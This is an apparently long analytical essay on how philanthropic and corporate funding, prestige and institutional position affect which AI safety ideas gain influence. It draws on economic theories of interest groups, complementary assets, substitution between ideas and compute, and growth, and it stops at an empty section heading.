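# How funding and prestige shape which AI safety ideas gain influence

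## What it means for an AI safety idea to gain influence, and who pays for the field

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody intended. Its central branch, alignment, is about getting AI systems to do what people actually want. The field produces several kinds of ideas. Some are research directions, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Some are tests, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Others are rules that companies write for themselves, such as a promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are in place, and legislatures can turn such rules into law.

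Only some AI safety ideas change how anyone builds or sells an AI system. Perhaps those ideas succeeded because they were good, or because someone rich, famous or well placed backed them. Choosing between these explanations requires first defining what it means for an idea to gain influence.

### Four stages of uptake

Hundreds of researchers can work on an idea that changes no product on the market, so any single measure of influence would be misleading. It is better to track an idea's uptake through four stages: other people research it, a company puts it into practice, a government adopts it, and someone enforces it.

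Testing models for dangerous capabilities is a useful example because the idea has reached all four, though it has only just reached the last. These tests, called evaluations, give a model tasks that would be alarming if it completed them, such as taking over a computer or helping to design a pathogen, and record how far it gets. Evaluations were a popular research topic early on. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The three research directions that excited them most were black-box evaluations (tests that look only at a model's inputs and outputs), mechanistic interpretability and governance research. McLean warned that the sample was not representative, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, took part.

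Companies took up evaluations at about the same time. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in setting up a fund of over $10 million, partly to pay for independent evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, now also include evaluations in their safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Governments followed. Britain and the United States set up institutes whose staff test models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so, but enforcement also depends on officials using that power against companies whose testing is inadequate.

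Mechanistic interpretability was on the same list of favourites but has fared differently. It drew a surge of young researchers, yet Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in the area. It is also hard to see what a legislator could so far require of a company based on interpretability, whereas an evaluation at least produces a result that an official can ask to see.

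An idea that succeeds at one stage may not succeed at the next, because different people decide at each stage and they want different things. A researcher can take up an idea because it is interesting and someone will fund it. The head of research at a company has to consider what it costs and whether it delays a release. A minister needs votes and legal authority, and an inspector needs staff, access to the model and a breach clear enough to prove in court. An idea needs these things before it has any effect, and economists call them complementary assets. The idea may also change along the way. A researcher may intend an evaluation as grounds for stopping a release, while a company may use it to decide which safeguards to add and a law may require only a report. Testing could then be adopted at every stage but no longer serve its original purpose.

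Companies can also keep an idea from reaching other researchers. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of this review affected which projects people would start. This is one person's account, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he doubted that this would be as easy now.

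### Capital, prestige and position

Three kinds of advantage might push an idea along whatever its merits.

Capital is money and what it buys, including computing power, staff, access to models, lobbying and advertising. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. No computer science department has those resources, so a professor with a sound idea about what goes wrong in training at this scale cannot test it.

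Prestige leads people to pay attention to a claim because of who makes it or where it comes from. Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, wanted to establish an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, approved an initial $10 million twelve days after its first conversation about the project, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funder had been speeding up all its approvals, so the medal may not fully explain how fast this one was. Still, few people without a Fields Medal could expect so much money so quickly for their first project in the field.

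Institutional position means holding a job with the power to decide, or with access to those who decide. A grantmaker at the same funder can have this power without being rich or well known. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder's AI teams, says a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but even the lower figure exceeds the yearly budget of most safety organisations.

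On paper the three are easy to separate. In practice each buys the others, as Tsimerman's medal brought in capital within a fortnight, and they tend to collect in the same people. Take METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and so had a large part in the history of testing told above. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Transformer described Christiano as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and noted that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving; the OpenAI Foundation has announced that he is joining its board. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving and other organisations in the same circle. Did testing spread because the idea was good, because respected people proposed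 it, because some of them held the right posts, or because their friends had money? All four stories fit. (Transformer is itself part of this circle, and disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

The field's critics also don't distinguish between capital, prestige and position. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His claim might be about any one of the three, but it is probably about all of them.

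Funders try to back people who will do well. If they choose well, the projects they fund will outperform the others even where the grant made no difference. This selection effect makes funding look more influential than it is, and it affects nearly every comparison between funded and unfunded work.

### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, though Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that other donors supplied over $200 million of what it directed in 2025 across all its causes. By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026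 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. They leave out biosecurity, and the description does not mention policy work, for which Coefficient Giving has a separate team. They also include commitments, which may take years to be paid out. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation Resolution, is about a sixth of the expected billion.

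Coefficient Giving's public grants database understates its funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, found only $240.6 million there for 2026 under the main AI fund, and neither the Resolution grant nor the Redwood one. For 2025, the bulletin's headline figure is $409 million, higher than Coefficient Giving's own $351 million, because Manifund added a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Any test of whether funding affects which ideas gain influence has to start from these incomplete and inconsistent figures.

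The other philanthropic funds are smaller, and several of their figures are guesses. Manifund expects the following for 2026:

| Fund | Expected in 2026 | What the figure leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | An aim from hiring materials that Longview has since removed; most of the money belongs to donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | up to $100m | A ceiling; Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and other causes |
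| Astralis Foundation | $100m | A target; Astralis had mobilised just over $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | Includes some work outside AI; leaves out three smaller themed rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $45m | First round only, with no list of grantees yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | Another Manifund database estimates $25m, mostly as a lump sum |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20m | AI safety only, a small part of its science funding |

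An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview at $350 million, which its compiler calculated by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The same edition put the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30 million, less than half the later figure.

Some of the rows also share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and Moskovitz $29 million, and both are also backing Lightcone Commons. Manifund's thirteen funders total about $1.85 billion for 2026, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving, but this total counts some dollars twice because funders give to one another.

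That sum includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and this may be the least certain figure in it. The Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, as The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reported, but that covers all its programmes, including curing diseases. Safety falls under what it calls AI resilience, together with biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but by November, Manifund noted, it had not published a list of them. The Foundation says its aims include supporting independent testing and evaluations, so a body whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price may end up paying the people who test OpenAI's models.

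A comparable figure for governments is hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project has £27 million for outside research and has named its first 60 grantees. This figure differs from the institute's budget because it excludes the institute's own staff and the models they test, and includes money from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. There is no public breakdown of who gave what. In the United States, federal research agencies have shown little interest in alignment work, which is one reason so many organisations depend on private donors.

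Frontier companies also pay for safety research, mainly by employing the people who do it. They give outsiders little compared with the philanthropies. The 2023 joint fund had little more than $10 million. Some of their outside support doesn't appear in cash totals, such as the credits worth up to $50,000 per project in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). They probably spend far more internally, but none of the funders' totals above includes that spending, and it would be difficult to add up even with the accounts open. OpenAI argues that responsible development needs safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". If so, a budget can't cleanly separate safety spending from product spending. For example, teaching a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe is a safety measure, but it also helps make a product that businesses will buy.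 OpenAI adds that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing. The missing figure is therefore a serious gap, because it covers work that few others can do.

Much of the philanthropic money comes from the AI industry. Anthropic's stock market listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible further $40 billion a year in giving to just two listings.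 In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hit the field's old donors as well as its new ones.

Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it gives the equity to a malaria charity by default, so that a financial interest in those companies doesn't influence its policy grants.

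### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first view is that money decides which ideas gain influence. If so, an idea's funding would predict its uptake better than its quality does, and good ideas without funders would stall. Research directions would grow after funders chose them and shrink when the funders left. Companies would adopt the safety ideas that cost them little, and laws would reflect the interests of whoever paid for the lobbying.

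Some people think an idea's merits determine its influence. They start from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one without using it up. They expect good arguments to spread even from people without money or standing, and funding to follow as funders read those arguments. They can point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, whose warnings most academics long dismissed as fringe. Many prominent researchers now credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. If this view is right, an underfunded idea should overtake a well-funded rival once the evidence favours it.

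The view that prestige decides which ideas gain influence assumes that people judge claims by the name attached, because nobody has time to check every claim. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". If this view is right, the same work will be received differently under different names, and people who already have recognition will gain more of it, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Hiding the names should also change how work is judged, which the other two views give little reason to expect.

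The three could each be right about a different stage, because a researcher can take up an argument after an evening's reading, but a regulator can't inspect anything without a budget.

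## The economic case that capital matters more than ideas

Most arguments that capital decides which ideas gain influence come from economics. Four of them often appear together, though they have different premises and don't all support the same conclusion. Some would show that money determines which competing ideas win, whatever their merits. Others would show only that a good idea has no effect until somebody pays for it, a much weaker claim that most believers in the power of ideas would accept.

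### Small groups with a lot at stake

Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and would cost five AI companies $100 million a year each. The public would gain $1 billion a year and the companies would lose half that, so the rule is worth having. But each company would hire several lobbyists to protect its $100 million, while a person with only $10 at stake wouldn't hire any.

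In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the public doesn't band together to get the rule passed. If it passes, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, and one person's contribution is too small to affect whether it passes. Rational, self-interested people therefore leave the work to others, even if they all agree that the rule is good. Olson made exceptions for small groups and large groups that can force people to contribute or reward them individually for doing so. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) gives examples of the large groups. Unions often make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer their members publications, referrals and insurance. Consumers have nothing similar, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation that worked mainly in their interest.

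In 1971 George Stigler applied this kind of reasoning to governments in *The theory of economic regulation*. A government can compel people, which no company can do. Industries want to use that power, above all to keep out new competitors, and political parties can supply it. In return, a party needs votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. Voters could punish the party for such deals, but a voter would lose more by finding out about any one deal than from the deal itself. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

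His main example was state limits on truck weight. Every American state had them by the early 1930s, just as trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though the same load does the same damage to the road in both cases. Across the country, limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

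If Stigler is right, arguments have very little effect on the outcome. Economists had long denounced the federal freight regulator for favouring the railways, and Stigler thought they might as well denounce a grocery chain for selling groceries. Preaching to the commissioners "misdirects attention", he wrote, because only a change in the agency's political support would change what it did. He later took the same view of Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected its farmers from imported grain. Economists like to claim credit for the repeal, but *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws* (Irwin, 1989) quotes Stigler as writing that economists have a "minor and scarcely detectable influence" on their societies. He thought free trade would have come even if the prime minister, Robert Peel, had been a stupid man, because Britain's manufacturers were growing and its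 farming classes were declining. On this view, good arguments accompany successful reforms only because the winning side uses whichever argument suits it.

For AI safety, this would mean that the rules most likely to pass are those that the largest companies can tolerate or even profit from. A testing requirement that cost every developer $50 million would be a minor expense for a frontier company, but it might put a small competitor out of business. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) mentions an example from another industry, in which Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

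Stigler's own evidence was weaker than his conclusion. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, at least among four-wheeled trucks, as one would expect if officials were trying to protect the roads. Stigler noted that the causation could run either way. He also looked at when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers, and admitted that those results were "not robust".

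A bigger difficulty is that well-organised industries sometimes lose. Sam Peltzman, who had developed Stigler's theory further, gave an example in the collection edited by Lancieri and colleagues. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted to let railways and trucking firms compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, came to the White House and explained that most members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, which ended the plan. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority. Within five years everything on the committee's 1971 list was law. Transport economists had understood the problem all along, so a new argument can't explain the change. Peltzman thought the old system had become too expensive. Inflation made falling prices politically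 valuable, and the losses of a bankrupt railway had become a federal expense.

Peltzman had already tested the theory on several deregulated industries, and Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989) gives his results. Railways, airlines, stockbroking and banking fitted well, because regulation was no longer profitable for the companies by the time it ended. Trucking didn't fit, because unionised truckers were earning over 30% extra under regulation and the gap was growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Long-distance telephone service was also a poor fit, since microwave technology had removed the original reason for a monopoly. Two economists at the meeting, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, also disputed some of the cases that seemed to fit, and argued that the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when deregulation came. *What caused airline deregulation* describes a rival explanation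 by Derthick and Quirk, who credited a "politics of ideas".

In 2021, Peltzman no longer defended the whole theory. Industries resist new regulation too often for anyone to believe that they usually ask for it. He still thought the theory explained what happens once regulation exists, when the industry "will be heard and heeded" by the agency that regulates it. If he is right, frontier companies may fail to block a safety rule but still greatly influence how officials write its details and whether anyone enforces them.

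The Corn Laws are also a harder case for Stigler than he allowed. In 1844 Conservative members of parliament voted 308 to 1 against considering repeal. Two years later, in the same parliament, 114 of them followed Peel and voted for it. The British economy can't have changed enough in two years to explain that. Irwin traced Peel's change of mind through his speeches and papers and concluded that economic ideas, rather than pressure from interest groups, were central to it. But Peel checked the economists' ideas against evidence. Their prevailing theory implied that wages would follow the price of food, so cheap grain would not help workers. Peel compared years of cheap and expensive grain and concluded that wages did not follow food prices. Irwin concedes that a politician's words may hide other motives, so the case is suggestive rather than conclusive.

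The theory also fits AI safety awkwardly, because philanthropists pay for much of the field. In a footnote, Olson set aside philanthropic groups, for which he thought his theory "not particularly useful". A donor like Dustin Moskovitz can pay to represent millions of people who would never organise themselves, so their diffuse interest does get lobbyists. But this took a Facebook fortune, so it hardly shows that ideas matter more than money.

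### An idea that anyone can copy

The nonrivalry of ideas, which their advocates often cite as a strength, can also keep inventors from profiting from them. In 1986, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often earn little from their inventions while imitators and other companies do well. He concluded that when copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets. In a later chapter, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he asked the same question about countries that are good at technology but don't reap the benefits.

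Suppose a researcher publishes a way to tell from a model's internal activity when it is lying. By the next morning every AI company has the method without paying for it, so the researcher has nothing to bargain with. But the method is only useful on models that people use, and a handful of companies own the most capable of those. An outsider can't afford to build a substitute. The companies therefore decide whether to run the test, on which models, and whether a bad result should delay a release. They also keep whatever customers will pay for a more trustworthy product.

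The argument depends on the idea being easy to copy. Secrecy can prevent copying if the product doesn't reveal how it works. According to *Teece (1986)* (2010), a set of online reading notes on the original article, secrecy is most effective for tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only by demonstration. If the lie-detection method worked only when its inventors tuned it by hand, a company would have to hire them or at least listen to them. But safety researchers rarely want to exploit this advantage, because they would like every company to use their methods.

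The complementary asset also has to be scarce. If only one company had a frontier model, its refusal to adopt a safeguard would be final. When several companies have one, a company that rejects a safeguard customers want may lose them to a competitor that adopts it. The idea then gets used, although its inventor still earns nothing.

Teece asked who makes money from an idea, which is a different question from which ideas gain influence. A researcher whose safeguard every company copies without paying has failed by his standard, but has got what most safety researchers want. To conclude that capital decides influence, we must also assume that the owners of the models will turn down good ideas that don't benefit them. They may well do so, but a theory of profits can't settle that, because it is a claim about how companies behave.

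### What a better idea is worth without computers

Suppose the owners are willing, and the only question is how much research gets done. Economists have a standard formula for how far a large supply of one input can make up for a shortage of another. With equal weights on ideas and computing power, it is:

Y = [0.5 I^r + 0.5 K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, I is ideas and K is computing power. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. The number r, which can't be higher than 1, measures how well one input can replace the other. When r is negative, the inputs are complements, like flour and ovens. A bakery with ten times the flour but the same oven won't bake ten times the bread. When r is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other.

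Suppose ideas increase tenfold while computing power stays the same. If r is −1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and output is 1 divided by 0.55, or about 1.8. Further improvements in ideas can only shrink the first term toward zero, so output can never go above 2. If r is 0.5, the same tenfold increase raises output to about 4.3, and output can keep growing without limit as ideas improve.

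The formula treats computing power and ideas identically, so the ceiling doesn't prove that computing power matters more. Tenfold computing power also gives 1.8 or 4.3, and a company that kept adding data centres without new ideas would also stay below 2. When r is negative, the input in short supply matters more. Starting from ten units of ideas and one of computing power, with r at −1, doubling the computing power raises output by 83%, while doubling the ideas raises it by 5%. If the starting amounts are reversed, so are the percentages.

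A university professor is in the first position. Suppose the professor has a hundredth of the computing power in the original example. With r at −1, ideas ten times as good would raise the professor's output by less than 1%. With r at 0.5, they would raise it almost ninefold. So whether an academic can make up for a lack of computing power with better ideas depends almost entirely on r, and people who say computing power is decisive are usually assuming a value for r.

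Economists normally estimate a related number, the elasticity of substitution σ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ. Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ between scientists and computing power was exactly 1, then tested that assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve explosively without more chips, which is plausible only if labour can substitute for computing power.

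Whitfill and Wu's data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, so a company that could easily replace researchers with computing should have shifted heavily towards computing. The companies seemed to do that. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee.

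They then measured experiments near the frontier instead of raw computing, since researchers may need a certain number of experiments rather than a certain amount of computing. Frontier models have grown so much that each such experiment takes far more computing than it used to, and its price had risen faster than wages. This measure gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

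Here is what those estimates would mean in the formula above, if researchers' labour stands for ideas:

| Case | σ | r | Output with ten times the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | extremely negative | 1.0 |
| Complements, as in the first example | 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Assumption in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Substitutes, as in the second example | 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
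| Whitfill and Wu, raw computing | 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 |

Data from the same companies over the same years thus produce both the best result for ideas in the table and the worst. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. The data for raw computing are better, but if that version were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they concede that it could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

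*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that assumes, rather than estimates, that σ is between 0 and 1. Its σ applies to different tasks within research rather than to ideas and computing power. The paper cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves that possibility to future research. It therefore gives no independent reason to prefer either of their results.

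Even a reliable value of σ would not fully answer the question about safety ideas. Whitfill and Wu counted employees, so a hundred brilliant researchers count the same as a hundred mediocre ones. They also studied research into better algorithms in general, and safety research is probably more varied. For example, someone can discover a worrying behaviour by talking to a model already on sale, whereas testing a new way of training a frontier model requires training one.

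Some ideas also reduce the need for computing power. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a trial a thousandth of the size gives the same result, researchers can run a thousand trials with the computing power that one full-size trial would need. Ideas of this kind might be the most valuable ones for a professor without a data centre.

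Money has one advantage that the formula leaves out. A company can hire people who have the ideas it lacks, though it can't be sure of hiring the right ones, whereas a researcher who needs computing power can't use ideas to get it unless someone rich finds them convincing. This is a better reason to treat capital as special than anything in the formula, but it depends on how well rich people judge research.

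### Five companies and one safeguard

A good safeguard can go unused even when every company knows about it and can afford it. Suppose there are five identical companies, and adopting a safeguard costs a company $10 million in engineering time and delayed releases. Each adoption makes an accident less likely, and since an accident would frighten every company's customers, each adoption is worth $4 million to each of the five companies, or $20 million in total. A single owner of all five would therefore adopt the safeguard everywhere, but a separately owned company would lose $6 million by adopting it.

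Separate owners would not. A company that adopts alone pays 10, gets back 4 and loses 6. Its four competitors gain 4 each for doing nothing. The choice looks no better if others go first:

| Competitors that adopt | Company's gain if it doesn't adopt | Company's gain if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |

Each company is 6 better off not adopting the safeguard, whatever the others do. So all five refuse and get nothing, though each would have gained 10 if all had adopted it. A better explanation of why the safeguard works would not help, because the companies already understand it. They will adopt it only if someone changes the payoffs, by paying each company a little more than 6 to adopt it or fining each a little more than 6 for refusing.

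The example assumes that the five companies can't make deals, but a group that small may be able to. Olson thought that a sufficiently small group with time to bargain would normally get what its members jointly wanted, though in his earlier book he expected voluntary action in small groups to stop short of what would be best for the group. Both outcomes are possible here. If three companies sign an agreement that lapses unless all three comply, each of them gains 2, so they have a reason to sign. The two that stay out gain 12 each, so every company would rather stay out while three others sign. The companies could spend a long time waiting for one another to sign, and companies racing to release better models don't have much time.

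The companies also have to be alike. A company with a much larger market share might gain 12 from its own adoption rather than 4, and would then adopt alone. Its smaller competitors would benefit at its expense, a pattern that Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Finally, the argument assumes that the safeguard stays expensive. If someone finds a way to provide the same protection for 3 instead of 10, each company gains 1 by adopting it whatever the others do, so nobody has to pay or compel companies to adopt it. The best way for a researcher without money to get a safeguard adopted may therefore be to make it cheaper, rather than to keep proving that it works.

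### Which arguments favour capital itself

A hypothetical case can separate the claim that capital decides which ideas gain influence from the claim that ideas merely need capital. Two safeguards cost the same to adopt, and one is clearly better, but the worse one has a richer backer. If capital decides, the worse one should win, but if ideas merely need capital, the better one should win once anyone funds it.

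Only interest-group theory clearly predicts that the worse safeguard will win. A party that needs votes and resources, and whose voters haven't studied either safeguard, has no reason to choose the better one. But even in this theory, influence depends on votes as well as money. The truckers who frightened Congress in 1971 had voters in most districts. Frontier companies employ far fewer people, so they would have to make up for the missing votes with money.

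Teece's argument supports a narrower claim about the power of capital. If the richer backer is the company that owns the model, it can install whichever safeguard it prefers, even if someone else has invented a better one. This holds only while no competitor can win customers with the better safeguard and no government requires it.

Under the production formula, the worse safeguard has no advantage. An owner of computing power who wants results gets more of them by backing the better idea. The five companies wouldn't adopt either safeguard unprompted, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one they would use if somebody paid them to. A legislature with no money to offer could also get them to adopt one, since a fine works as well as a subsidy. Both arguments therefore show that ideas need support, which in the case of the five companies need not be financial.

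The weaker claim can turn into the stronger one when there are very few funders. A researcher with ten possible funders can be refused by nine and still go ahead, but if there is only one, its refusal ends the project, and its opinion of the idea matters more than the idea's quality. AI safety is somewhere between these two cases, with Coefficient Giving and a dozen smaller funders.

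## The case that ideas matter more than money

John Maynard Keynes took the opposite view thirty-five years before Stigler's article. At the end of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he wrote that people greatly overrate the power of vested interests compared with the slow spread of ideas. He thought that politicians and businessmen who pride themselves on being practical are usually following some long-dead economist. In his view, ideas take time to have an effect because few people take up new theories after about thirty, so officials mostly apply what they learned when they were young.

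The spread of Keynes's own theory seems to support his view, since many Western governments had adopted some version of it by the 1960s. But a theory that recommends spending more in a slump suits politicians, and Stigler could have replied that they used it for that reason. The delay before ideas affect policy is also a problem for AI safety, because a student who reads about alignment today might be running a ministry in 2050, too late to influence a model released next spring.

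### Interests depend on ideas

Keynes contradicted the interest-group theory but didn't explain where it goes wrong, which the economist Dani Rodrik tried to do in 2014. A company that lobbies against a safety rule must already have decided what it wants, what the rule would do to it, and what it could do instead. Rodrik argued that all of these are ideas, and that a new idea can change them even if the same people stay in power. *The Political Economy of Ideas* (Mukand and Rodrik, 2018) later presented a model in which ideas and interests influence each other, combining the views of Keynes and Friedrich Hayek with those of Stigler and Gary Becker.

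Rodrik's best example is Chinese farming in the late 1970s. Farmers had to deliver grain to the state at low fixed prices, and the state sold it cheaply to workers in the cities. Freeing the price would have produced more grain, but it would have cut the state's revenue and ended cheap food for the workers, so interest-group theory predicts no reform. The government instead kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell any surplus at market prices. This gave farmers a reason to grow more, and the state and the workers lost nothing. The planners got the idea from farmers who were already selling grain illegally.

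A similar trick might work for AI. For example, companies might fight a testing rule less if it applied only to future models, because they would keep all the revenue they already earn.

The Chinese case is less clear-cut than Rodrik suggests. He says that the ideas of those in power changed rather than the structure of power, but he also says that the leadership refused to consider such reforms until Mao died, and a dictator's death is a large change in who holds power. Rodrik complains, with some justice, that interest-group theorists explain everything after the fact, concluding from a reform's success that its opponents can't have been very strong. The same complaint applies to him, because anyone looking back at a successful reform can find a new idea to credit.

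His argument also applies to the example of the five companies that all refused a worthwhile safeguard. Those companies knew exactly what they would gain, but real companies have to guess, and research can change their guess. Suppose each company believes that every adoption, by itself or another company, is worth $4 million to it, and a study then convinces all five that the figure is $12 million. A company that adopts alone now pays $10 million and gets back $12 million, so all five will adopt without a subsidy or a fine.

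But if people's interests depend on their beliefs, others can gain by influencing those beliefs. Rodrik himself compares spending on persuasion to spending on inventions, and he notes that before the 2008 financial crisis banks argued that deregulation would benefit the public. A frontier company can likewise pay for research suggesting that accidents are unlikely. Money can therefore matter even if ideas shape interests, because it can buy some of the ideas.

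### Why more capital isn't enough

Another argument for ideas comes from the theory of economic growth. In 1956 Robert Solow published a model of what happens when a country keeps investing in machines. A simple version is:

y = A × k^(1/3)

In the equation y = Ak^(1/3), y is output per worker, k is machines per worker, and A is the level of technology, which includes any idea that lets people get more from the same machines. Because of the power of one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Suppose 5% of machines wear out each year and the country invests 20% of its output in new ones. At first, investment exceeds wear and the stock grows. With A at 1, growth stops at 8 machines per worker, where output is 2 and investment and wear are both 0.4.

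| Case | Machines per worker when growth stops | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Invests 20%, A = 1 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Invests 40%, A = 1 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| Invests 20%, A = 2 | 22.6 | 5.7 |

Doubling the investment rate raises output by 41%, and then growth stops again. Doubling A nearly triples output, partly because a richer country can afford more machines. Growth then stops too, but A can double again, while no country can invest more than its entire output.

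Paul Romer's 1990 model explains where better technology comes from, which Solow's model didn't. In Romer's model, people do research because it is profitable. Ideas are nonrival, meaning many people can use the same idea at once, so one discovery can raise the output of every worker who uses it.

Solow and Romer's work thus counters the view that a company can get better AI just by buying more chips, but it doesn't show that ideas can do without money. Another economist, Chad Jones, pointed out that research expanded enormously during the twentieth century while economic growth did not speed up. If each new idea takes more researchers than the last, someone has to keep paying for more of them. And if AI systems learn to do research themselves, more chips will mean more ideas, and the distinction between capital and ideas will become less clear.

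These models also explain little about which ideas people use. Solow's A counts a technology only once it raises output, so even a brilliant safeguard adds nothing to it if no company installs it. The models therefore barely weaken Teece's argument, and the only remedy Keynes or Rodrik offers is to persuade whoever owns the AI model.

### Are funders short of money or of projects?

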